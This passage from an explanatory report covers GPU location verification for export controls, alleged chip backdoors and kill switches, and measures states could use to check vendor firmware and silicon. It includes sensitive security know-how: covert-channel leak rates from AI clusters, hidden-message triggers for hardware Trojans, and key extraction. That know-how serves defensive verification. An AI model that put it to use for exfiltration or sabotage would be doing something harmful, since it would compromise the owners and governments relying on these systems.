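The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. If the landmark has no information about *p*, it should use zero. A round trip of 10 milliseconds then places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark.

This assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio signals in air move at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of radio links could answer from farther away. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed:

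| Round trip | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

Suppose an exporter sells a GPU to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. A signal takes at least 3 milliseconds to make the round trip through fibre. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so the measured time might be 8 milliseconds. At the speed of signals in fibre, that places the chip within 800 kilometres of the landmark, or within 1,200 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the measurement rules it out.

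The method can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. A smuggler can delay a signal but can't make it arrive sooner than is physically possible. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. To find out, investigators would have to repeat the test, try another landmark or visit the site.

Accuracy matters most near borders. If a data centre in northern Vietnam were 150 kilometres from China, a landmark beside it would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a location in China for a signal travelling through fibre, or within 1 millisecond for one travelling at the speed of light. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the best achievable accuracy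 at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), or about a third of a millisecond in a fibre round trip. That would be enough to identify the country in most cases, but not the building.

The cost depends on how many landmarks the system needs. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that a software-only solution would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, so the two estimates evidently cover different things. It would be cheaper to rent existing cloud servers, as the people who demonstrated the method on H100 chips did. Even the highest figure is small compared with the $1 billion in chips that reached China in three months.

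### Which part of the GPU would sign the reply

Without a signature, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer on behalf of a GPU in China. If a signature is required, that computer has to forward each random number to the GPU and wait for the signed reply, which adds the delay that the test is designed to detect.

The key therefore has to stay inside the GPU, as the attestation key already does. A location check that reused the attestation key would probably involve the same controller, most likely the GPU System Processor, and depend on the same closed firmware.

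Someone who extracted a chip's key could sign replies from anywhere in the world, as researchers did with attestation reports after they obtained AMD's keys. A smuggler has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to try. But unless the attacker finds a flaw common to all the chips, extracting each key takes skill and effort, so signed replies would still make large shipments harder to hide.

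The controller's speed also matters, because every millisecond of uncertainty about how long it takes to sign adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. A designer could reduce this problem by keeping the signing out of the timed part of the exchange. The chip would first choose some secret random bits and send the landmark a signed commitment to them. During the timed part, it would combine those bits with the landmark's challenge, which takes almost no time. It would sign a record of the exchange afterwards. Cryptographers call this distance bounding. It would work only if the secret bits stayed inside the GPU until the landmark's challenge arrived.

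A GPU normally reaches the internet through the server that contains it, so the landmark's message and the GPU's reply both pass through the server's network card and software. This adds more delay, but it also lets the owner see that a message has come in and refuse to deliver it. A location check of this kind is therefore hard to hide from a careful operator, although refusing it might breach the sales contract.

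### What Nvidia can already do

Reuters reported on 9 December 2025, in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in. The company had demonstrated the software privately but not released it. Customers could install it as an optional update, and it would use the GPU's confidential-computing features, which include the attestation key. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, Nvidia officially presented it as a tool for managing fleets of GPUs.

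That month Nvidia announced the software as Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free service that shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors their condition and verifies their integrity cryptographically. Nvidia offers it as an open-source project. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server telemetry (automatic measurements) and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

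Nvidia was slow to describe Fleet Intelligence as a way to enforce export controls. It confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

On 12 November 2026 MIT Technology Review published an interview in which Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the safeguards in the Chip Security Act. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying that they "never put anything in writing" but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster had not asked the representatives why the company did not adopt such tools voluntarily.

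Foster, who sponsored the bill, is the only named witness to these conversations. His account is still believable because it is consistent with the H100 prototypes, Nvidia's earlier remark about feasibility and the existence of Fleet Intelligence. It also makes it doubtful that the trade association's phrase "potentially infeasible" describes Nvidia's own position. The reported conversations were about the safeguards in the bill, so they are not evidence that Nvidia can disable a chip.

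Less than three weeks later, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for neocloud providers outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Nvidia described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia said that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would continue to visit customers' sites. An earlier Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, had described a similar condition for Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner status.

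According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang told the Senate that the company had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

This weakens the contrast that Reber drew in 2025 between optional software and compulsory controls. A non-American neocloud will know about Fleet Intelligence and may be able to read its code, so the tool is a disclosed control, not a backdoor. But the neocloud can no longer refuse the tool and keep buying from Nvidia on the same terms. Companies that are free to refuse may also feel pressure to accept. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy GPUs. The Commerce Department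 had just introduced new licence requirements for exports to Malaysia and four other countries.

Fleet Intelligence is also easier to use on honest customers than on smugglers. A shell company that plans to disappear will not keep the software running, and a buyer in Shenzhen has no reason to install it. Investigators would see only that a chip had stopped reporting, which also happens when a GPU fails or sits in storage. The missing signal would be useful if a central register recorded who bought each chip and someone could send an inspector. IAPS recommends combining delay measurements with such a register.

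### Four capabilities and the evidence for each

The word "backdoor" in the Chinese statement covers several abilities that would need different mechanisms. The public evidence for them is very uneven:

| Capability | What supports it | What nobody has publicly shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the chip's location | Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence; prototypes on H100 chips | A GPU that reports its location without software installed by the operator |
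| Sending data about the chip's use | Nvidia's description of its monitoring service | Hidden reports from an H20 or any other data-centre GPU |
| Disabling the chip remotely | American proposals for licences; Nvidia's control of signed firmware | A working kill switch |
| Secretly reading the owner's data | The wide access that privileged firmware probably has | Firmware that does this, or a record of data leaving a machine |

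The regulator was right that Nvidia had the means to build location reporting. The key was in the chips by July 2025, and a few months later Nvidia had software that used the chips' security features. Nobody has shown that the H20 was reporting its location to Nvidia or the US government at the time of the summons. Reuters described a function that customers would have to install, which is very different from secret tracking.

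A verifier can locate a chip without learning what it is doing. Transformer notes that delay measurements reveal neither the chip's exact site nor the data on it. Fleet Intelligence collects more than a location check needs, since it also monitors the condition of the GPUs. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says chips already transmit information about their temperature and power consumption. These readings do not contain a model's weights, but a series of them could indicate when a company is running a large training job and roughly how many GPUs it is using. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) therefore addresses people who rent GPUs from a neocloud as well as the companies that own them. The renters may not have been asked for their consent.

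The evidence for remote shutdown consists of plans. In the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) proposed licences for AI chips that expire after a limited time. Newsroom America reports that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, which would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. A chip with an expiring licence would stop without a command if no renewal arrived, so the owner could not prevent a shutdown by cutting the chip's network connection.

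Such a system could use the same key as location verification. The verifier would confirm the chip's identity and location, then decide whether to renew its licence. This helps explain why Chinese officials treat tracking and shutdown as one problem, even though the Chip Security Act requires only verification. If Congress passed Foster's later proposal, the control would be public, so it wouldn't be a backdoor under Zdziarski's definition, but the US government could still use it to stop a foreign owner's machine.

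Nvidia could also try to disable existing chips with a firmware update, but an owner who kept the old driver would keep the old firmware. A secret shutdown command already in the firmware would not require an update, but Nvidia denies that any such command exists.

The evidence is weakest for the suspicion that the chips secretly read data. Even if malicious firmware read a model in the GPU's memory, it would have to send the data out through the server, where the owner can monitor network traffic. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had issued a general warning that manufacturers might order foreign devices to collect data and send it back. When the regulator summoned Nvidia, it mentioned only two specific abilities, tracking and remote shutdown, and did not allege that an H20 had copied anyone's data.

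## How a state that distrusts the vendor can limit or check these processors

The safety of a machine with a management processor depends partly on what its owner can do to limit or check that processor. A government that distrusts Intel, AMD or Nvidia can argue that the machine is unsafe because the processor has full access to it, the processor's code is hidden, only the vendor can change that code, and the vendor answers to a government. Each of these claims is partly true.

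### The argument from hidden code

The premise that these processors can access a user's data fits AMD best, because the PSP has the highest privilege on the chip and AMD's enclaves depend on it. It probably fits Nvidia too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) quotes a description of the GPU System Processor as having "full access to everything in the GPU". The premise is weaker for Intel's engine, since VT-d can block its path to main memory and TDX keeps devices out of protected memory. A processor that can read data also needs a way to send it out. Intel's engine has its own network drivers, but a GPU's controllers have to send everything through the server.

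The vendors hide their code to different degrees. Researchers have unpacked and read much of the compiled firmware for version 11 of Intel's engine and for early PSPs, and AMD has published the source of one PSP program. Nvidia's GPU firmware is the most hidden, and Gu and colleagues could observe it only from outside.

Only the vendor can produce new firmware that the processor will accept, unless someone steals the signing key or finds a way around the signature check. But an update usually arrives as a file that someone has to install, so the owner or cloud provider has some say over when the firmware changes.

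Every processor vendor is subject to some country's courts, so a government might be able to compel it to sign hidden firmware. That does not show that any government has done so, and no such order to Intel, AMD or Nvidia has become public. Chinese agencies can avoid vendors subject to American courts by buying Chinese processors, but a foreign buyer of those processors would have the same worry about Beijing.

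Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that the vendor could add or use a backdoor and that the owner might not notice, not that a chip contains one. An ordinary company can accept that risk, but a state that keeps a rival's AI model or its own military secrets on the machine might not.

Suspicion of a backdoor can do damage even if none exists. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that if states think monitoring of AI chips is likely enough to fail, they may stop relying on it to check each other. A vendor's denial does little to reduce that suspicion. The owner needs evidence that does not come from the vendor, or a way to use the chip without trusting it.

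### What proposals for AI agreements say about chip firmware

Researchers who study how states could verify AI agreements have thought hardest about this problem, because they have to assume that a government and its chip companies may cheat together. None of the main proposals requires states to take the firmware in today's chips on trust.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, treats security features inside AI chips as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and espionage. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation chips are robust. Some flaws would be impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore want evidence from outside the chip as well.

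Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states must verify a computer from the hardware up, because remote attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. They do not think a state can check an advanced chip adequately after manufacture, so states would have to build such chips cooperatively or base verification on simpler chips that inspectors can examine.

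*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a data centre both sides trust might take years of collaboration. Open-source processors exist, but they are far slower than leading AI chips. The paper also allows that several layers of ordinary security might be enough, even if the AI hardware inside them is insecure.

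Petrie and Aarne propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, which would add a second, more trustworthy computer beside each AI chip. This small "guarantee processor" would have an open design and sit inside a tamper-evident enclosure. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can then check what the chip is doing without trusting the chip's own firmware.

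The guarantee processor could contain a backdoor too. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying three from different manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and letting the majority decide. A saboteur would then need to corrupt two suppliers to change the result. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that adding processors may create more opportunities for a single compromised processor to disrupt the AI chip. They estimate that if manufacturers built the hardware into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development. Adding the hardware to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could undo it more easily.

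These proposals differ on whether anyone should be able to stop a chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes agreements in which the devices only report compliance and states respond to violations by other means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would let an executive council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. A state that fears Nvidia's signing key might accept a disclosed, internationally controlled kill switch more readily than a secret one, but it would have to trust the council instead.

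### Switching off what the owner does not need

An owner can remove some of the processor's functions without waiting for a treaty. On many Intel PCs, setting the HAP bit or deleting modules with me_cleaner stops remote administration and most of the Management Engine's other programs. The start-up code and boot ROM remain, so an implant in either would survive.

Some milder steps are less likely to break the machine. The owner can leave AMT unprovisioned and make sure VT-d is on. Using a network card that the engine has no driver for would presumably remove the engine's direct route to the network.

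These steps suit an office PC better than an AI data centre. AMD's enclaves cannot work without the PSP, and Nvidia's driver needs the GPU System Processor to initialise the GPU. A state that wants to use these enclaves or GPUs has to leave the management processor running and restrict what it can communicate.

### Cutting the machine off from outside networks

An air gap makes that restriction complete by removing every network connection between the machine and the outside, while guards keep other transmitters out of the building. Harack and colleagues describe how an operator could still deliver files by sending encrypted data on one physical device and the decryption keys separately.

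Firmware on an air-gapped machine has no network connection over which to send secrets, and Baker and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily send a message to many isolated devices at once. Isolation also blocks remote updates and location checks. But it only helps a party that fears leaks or remote commands, not a state that needs to know whether an attestation report from a rival's machine is genuine.

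A data centre that answers questions from customers cannot be fully isolated. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for this case. It works roughly as follows:

1. Every cable between the AI cluster and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender could use to hide a message. Where it needs random values, the operator and the inspecting state generate them together, so neither can choose them.
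3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information.
4. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only these hashes to the inspecting state. Passive optical splitters let each side watch what the other side's equipment does.
5. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility that can rerun the computation.

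The gateway does not need any processor that both sides trust. It is designed to catch an operator who runs secret workloads, but it could also catch an implant in the vendor's firmware, which would have to send its data through the same cables. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete design on real hardware.

They also think that trying to stop every bit from leaking is "likely futile". A model's answers can contain information hidden in small variations that look like normal rounding differences. Even with checks that rerun the computation, they estimate that about 0.1 bits could escape with each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could therefore leak 40 million bits per second in the worst case. Making the computation exactly repeatable would reduce this leak. Information could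 also leak much more slowly through faked hardware failures that cut answers off at chosen points. Each could convey about 13 bits, and since the cluster could be expected to have about 96 real failures a day, this could leak roughly 1,000 bits a day.

Whether such a channel matters depends on what the attacker wants to steal. If the owner has reduced every hidden channel to 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte of model weights (8 trillion bits) would take about 253 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second.

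| Hidden channel | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits per day (faked failures) | About 6 hours | About 22 million years |
| 1,000 bits per second | About a quarter of a second | About 253 years |
| 40 million bits per second (worst case for model answers) | About 6 millionths of a second | About 2.3 days |

The stolen 256-bit key is useful only to someone who also has the encrypted weights. An intelligence agency might have recorded them when the owner sent them over the internet, or copied them from a stolen backup. It could then use the key to decrypt the whole model at once. Otherwise, the weights are still inside the building, and the agency can't recover them from the key alone.

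The owner can therefore reduce the damage by controlling encrypted copies as carefully as unencrypted ones. Physical delivery helps because it leaves no network traffic to record. Changing the key later protects new copies, but the old key still opens any copy made earlier. A signing key is different because a thief can use it without an encrypted copy. Someone who obtained a chip's attestation key this way could forge its reports, as researchers did with keys from AMD's processors.

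A hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in a chip, can sabotage a machine without an outgoing channel. It can stay inactive until it receives a particular input, then corrupt a calculation or stop the machine. *VeriChat* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for checking chip designs, includes a test circuit with this kind of trigger. When three particular bytes arrive in a row, the circuit leaks an encryption key through a status light over eight clock cycles.

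Three bytes have about 16.8 million possible values, so random data would set off this trigger about once every 17 megabytes. A real saboteur would use a longer sequence. Sixteen bytes have 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, so no tester would hit the right one by chance. An attacker could hide the sequence in a customer's question or a training file, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of hidden messages entering the data centre to future work. A trigger could also be a date or a count of operating hours, which even a perfect air gap would not block.

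Another limit is that information can leak physically. Cankaya and colleagues list radio emissions, signals on power lines and heat as possible channels out of a facility. Harack and colleagues add that transmitters keep getting smaller and that a small drone could carry one in. An owner who controls the site can search for leaks and transmitters more easily than for something hidden in a GPU's firmware, but has to keep searching.

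### Holding the firmware at one inspected version

Besides isolation, which limits what malicious firmware can send, a state can freeze the firmware version to limit when such firmware can arrive. Engineers from both states would study one version, record its hash and agree to accept only machines that run it. The operator would write-protect the flash chip and keep the same driver files, since Nvidia delivers some of its GPU firmware with the driver.

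This stops a malicious update written after the inspection, including one that the vendor signs for a single customer. It doesn't remove anything that was already in the inspected version, the boot ROM or the silicon. The inspectors need either the source code or a lot of time to study the compiled code. If the vendor encrypts the firmware, they also need its cooperation.

Checking that the frozen version is still in place is difficult. Baker and colleagues note that firmware takes part in its own attestation, so malicious firmware might hide itself. They suggest that inspectors may need to open some chips and read the memory that stores the firmware. If the hardware's designer is also under suspicion, the two states could calculate the expected measurements themselves by emulating a correct start-up on a system they both trust.

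A correct report also shows only what the chip was running at one moment, so an operator could run the approved firmware for the check and something else afterwards. Baker and colleagues propose requesting attestation at random times, or using a hardware counter that records any time the chip spends running without approved firmware. Electricity meters could help show whether the machine restarted between checks.

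Freezing firmware also keeps out security fixes. A state that had frozen AMD's firmware in September 2025 would have missed the fix a month later for RMPocalypse, a flaw that an operator could have used to take control of protected virtual machines. A known flaw can be tolerable on some isolated machines because few people can reach them, but isolation doesn't protect an enclave, which has to resist an operator who always has access.

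The states would therefore need a way to move together from one inspected version to the next. Petrie and Aarne propose that a flexHEG accept an update only after enough of the parties named in advance have approved it. Requiring every party's approval would let any one of them block an urgent repair, but if only a few had to approve, they could install an update the others have not examined.

### Publishing source that reproduces the signed file

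Source code would be much easier for inspectors to study than compiled firmware, but studying it would help only if the chip runs what the source describes. A reproducible build, in which an outsider compiles the published source and compares the result with the vendor's file, would establish this. If even one bit differs, the two files' hashes won't match.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) states the general principle that people should be able to detect tampering without trusting the producer or whoever delivered the file. AI models don't meet this standard because training involves randomness, so nobody can repeat it and get exactly the same weights. Firmware is easier to check because a compiler can produce the same output every time if developers leave out details that change between builds, such as the date.

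If firmware built from the published source matches the firmware the vendor ships, the vendor has not published clean source and shipped something else. The match does not show that the source is harmless, because a backdoor that looks like an ordinary bug would be in both the source and the firmware. The compiler could also insert malicious code, so careful inspectors would build the firmware with tools from several independent suppliers. Nobody has yet matched a build of AMD's published SEV code to the firmware AMD ships.

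The customer also has to know that the reproduced file matches the one on the machine. Nvidia's attestation reports contain firmware hashes that allow this comparison, but AMD's identify the firmware only by version number.

### A public log of every signed release

A vendor could publish the true source code for the version that everyone receives and still sign a different version for one target. A public log addresses this by requiring the vendor to enter the hash of every firmware image it signs. Nobody can delete or change an entry without others noticing. Web browsers already rely on similar logs to detect false website certificates.

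The usual design is a tree of hashes. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, represents the whole log. To prove that a firmware image is in a log of *n* entries, the operator supplies about log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes, or about 20 for a million entries, which let anyone recompute the root. Customers in different countries compare roots to check that the operator is showing them all the same log.

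The log works when customers refuse any attestation report that contains an unlisted hash, because the boot ROM checks only the signature and would run an image the vendor had signed in secret. A vendor who wanted to attack one of these customers would then have to publish evidence of the attack, which researchers could find even years later. Customers can compare their reports with the expected firmware values on Nvidia's server, but Nvidia controls the server and could in principle show one customer a different list.

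A log would be most useful to a state that fears a secret court order, because it would make a targeted update much riskier for the vendor and the government behind it. It offers no protection from a backdoor in the public release, and an entry does not show what the code does.

### Open roots of trust

The measures so far leave the boot ROM and its surrounding circuits under the vendor's control. Two projects are publishing designs for this part of the chip as well.

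OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust that Google and its partners developed over seven years. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the first version, made by Nuvoton, is on sale in Chromebooks. In March 2026 Google expected to deploy it in its own data centres later that year. Buyers can study the design, buy the chip from a supplier or arrange their own manufacturing. Developers run more than 40,000 tests on the design every night.

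OpenTitan also supports ownership transfer, which lets the owner take control of firmware updates. This addresses the complaint that only the vendor can change the code. But the Chromebook version is a separate security chip and does not replace the management processor inside a CPU. OpenTitan's timeline lists Darjeeling, a first design for integration into larger chips, which the company Rivos sent for manufacture in October 2025.

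Caliptra is closer to the processors that governments worry about. Microsoft founded the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia. *Caliptra* (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), a set of slides from the open-hardware group that hosts the project, describes a block to be built into data-centre CPUs, GPUs and storage drives. The project publishes the specification, the hardware design and the firmware. Anyone can contribute, but a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. The project released version 2.1 of the hardware design in October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025).

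Microsoft reports "broad adoption" of Caliptra since the first version, but a buyer cannot tell from this which CPUs and GPUs contain it or how much they depend on it. The processors that researchers have studied most closely, up to AMD's Zen 5 and Nvidia's Blackwell, start from their vendors' own closed controllers. A state would need to ask about each model it buys.

A chip that contains Caliptra may also contain other privileged firmware. Caliptra, which is open, could correctly verify the signature on a closed program that then gains access to everything. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors must confirm that an open root of trust controls the start-up and is not a decoy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore recommends extending designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and encouraging companies to open existing modules such as Nvidia's GPU System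 Processor.

Publishing a design lets experts look for mistakes and hidden functions in it, but does not prove that the factory made the chip from that design.

### Taking sampled chips apart

Checking the silicon destroys the chips that are examined. Technicians remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. They compare the images with the claimed layout, then check that the layout matches the claimed circuit. If the designer is also under suspicion, experts must examine the circuit itself for backdoors, because these comparisons can't reveal a backdoor that was part of the design.

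Modern chips have up to 100 layers and features a few nanometres across. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up inspection by taking many copies of a chip, stripping each to a different layer and scanning them all at once. Inspectors could also scan only the security module, which would be much cheaper but could miss a Trojan elsewhere on the chip.

A more basic difficulty, according to Harack and colleagues, is that no one knows how to image an advanced chip completely without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors can therefore examine only chips that nobody will use, and must infer the condition of the rest.

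The inference works well if the attacker altered many chips. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips in a shipment contain a Trojan, and inspectors choose *n* chips at random and never miss a Trojan in a chip they examine. In a large shipment, the probability that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1 per cent of the chips are bad, inspecting 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad one. At $30,000 per chip, the inspection would destroy $9 million of hardware, not counting the laboratory work. If only one chip in a shipment of 100,000 is bad, a sample of 300 has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Harack and colleagues note that one modified chip could be enough for some attacks, such as stealing unencrypted data from the group of chips it works with.

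Some Trojans are also hard to see. An attacker can alter a transistor's doping, the impurities that determine how it conducts, without changing the shape of any wire. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) cites research on such Trojans from 2013 and a 2014 paper on reverse-engineering such circuits. Baker and colleagues cite other work suggesting that careful delayering can reveal even Trojans that use analogue effects. Inspectors therefore have some chance of finding hidden Trojans, but a photograph that shows no tampering is weaker evidence of a safe chip than it appears.

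Monitoring the factory can help catch what other checks miss. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hardware Trojans mainly in early design and manufacturing. A person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A silicon backdoor would therefore need more accomplices, or better concealment, than a malicious firmware update. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) that no single technique protects enough. They recommend combining several and putting the most effort into the most critical chips.

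A smaller state may not have a laboratory that can inspect these chips. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, a post on verifiable enclave chips, asks why a user should trust a third party's inspection. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verification authorities. Sending samples to laboratories in rival countries would also help, since those laboratories would be unlikely to conceal the same backdoor.

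Reviewing every line of the PSP's firmware would not reveal an extra circuit beside the PSP, and even a perfect scan of the silicon would miss a malicious program delivered after the scan. Firmware review and chip inspection can make a backdoor less likely, but neither can prove that there is none.

How much less likely depends on the search. If an analyst initially gives a backdoor probability *p*, and the search would find an existing one with probability *d*, the probability after finding nothing is

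*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a processor contains a backdoor, and a search then finds nothing. If the search would find half of all backdoors, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 5 per cent. If it would find nine in ten, the estimate should fall to about 1 per cent. Nobody has a reliable figure for this detection rate when the opponent is an intelligence agency that knows how inspectors work. A good test would be to plant backdoors in some chips and see how many the inspectors find.

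States that still can't trust the chips after these measures can switch them off. *The Closing Window* describes this as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the hardware has no power. The draft treaty contains a similar rule for chips whose use the parties cannot verify. Inspectors can check that a machine is off without trusting its firmware, but the owner loses all the income it could have produced.

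### The vendors' case for secrecy and sole signing

Vendors have commercial reasons to keep their designs closed. Harack and colleagues point out that leading chip designers and manufacturers stay ahead partly through trade secrets, and that their home governments would see disclosure as an economic and even a military risk. Some of the code may also belong to other companies.

They also have a security argument for secrecy. It makes attackers work harder, which delays attacks when a boot ROM contains a flaw that no update can repair. Petrie and Aarne note that hardware security companies commonly rely on obscurity, in a field where attackers have a greater advantage than they do against cryptography. Researchers found many of Intel's and AMD's flaws only after learning how to unpack the firmware, which gives the argument some support.

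Secrecy protects less than it seems to, because a well-funded intelligence agency can reverse-engineer the chips, even though ordinary customers and most independent researchers cannot. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips, so disclosure might harm vendors less than they fear. Vendors could help compensate for keeping their code closed by hiring leading outside laboratories to attack their products, but Baker and colleagues found that hardware companies rarely do this. AMD's and Nvidia's support for Caliptra shows that they do not consider secrecy essential for every root of trust.

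The case for letting only one party sign firmware is stronger. If anyone could install firmware on a management processor, so could malware, which would then remain after the operating system was replaced and hide from security software. A single signer can release fixes quickly, and customers know whom to hold responsible. Giving each owner a key would create many more keys for criminals to steal.

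Enclaves strengthen the argument further because they are meant to protect data from the machine's owner. If a cloud provider could sign its own PSP firmware, it could read its customers' virtual machines and issue false attestation reports about them. A state that sends its model to a rival's data centre needs someone other than the rival to control the firmware. Ownership transfer would make that state's position worse unless the attestation report showed who had approved the code and the state could refuse to proceed.

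This is a good reason to keep the signing key away from the operator, but the vendor need not have sole control of signing. A chip could require signatures from the vendor and from both states. The vendor would still write the repairs, but neither it nor its government could install anything without the other parties' approval. Existing boot ROMs generally check only the vendor's signature, so this would require new silicon, a transfer of signing authority with the vendor's help, or a separate device, such as a flexHEG, that enforces the rule from outside the chip.
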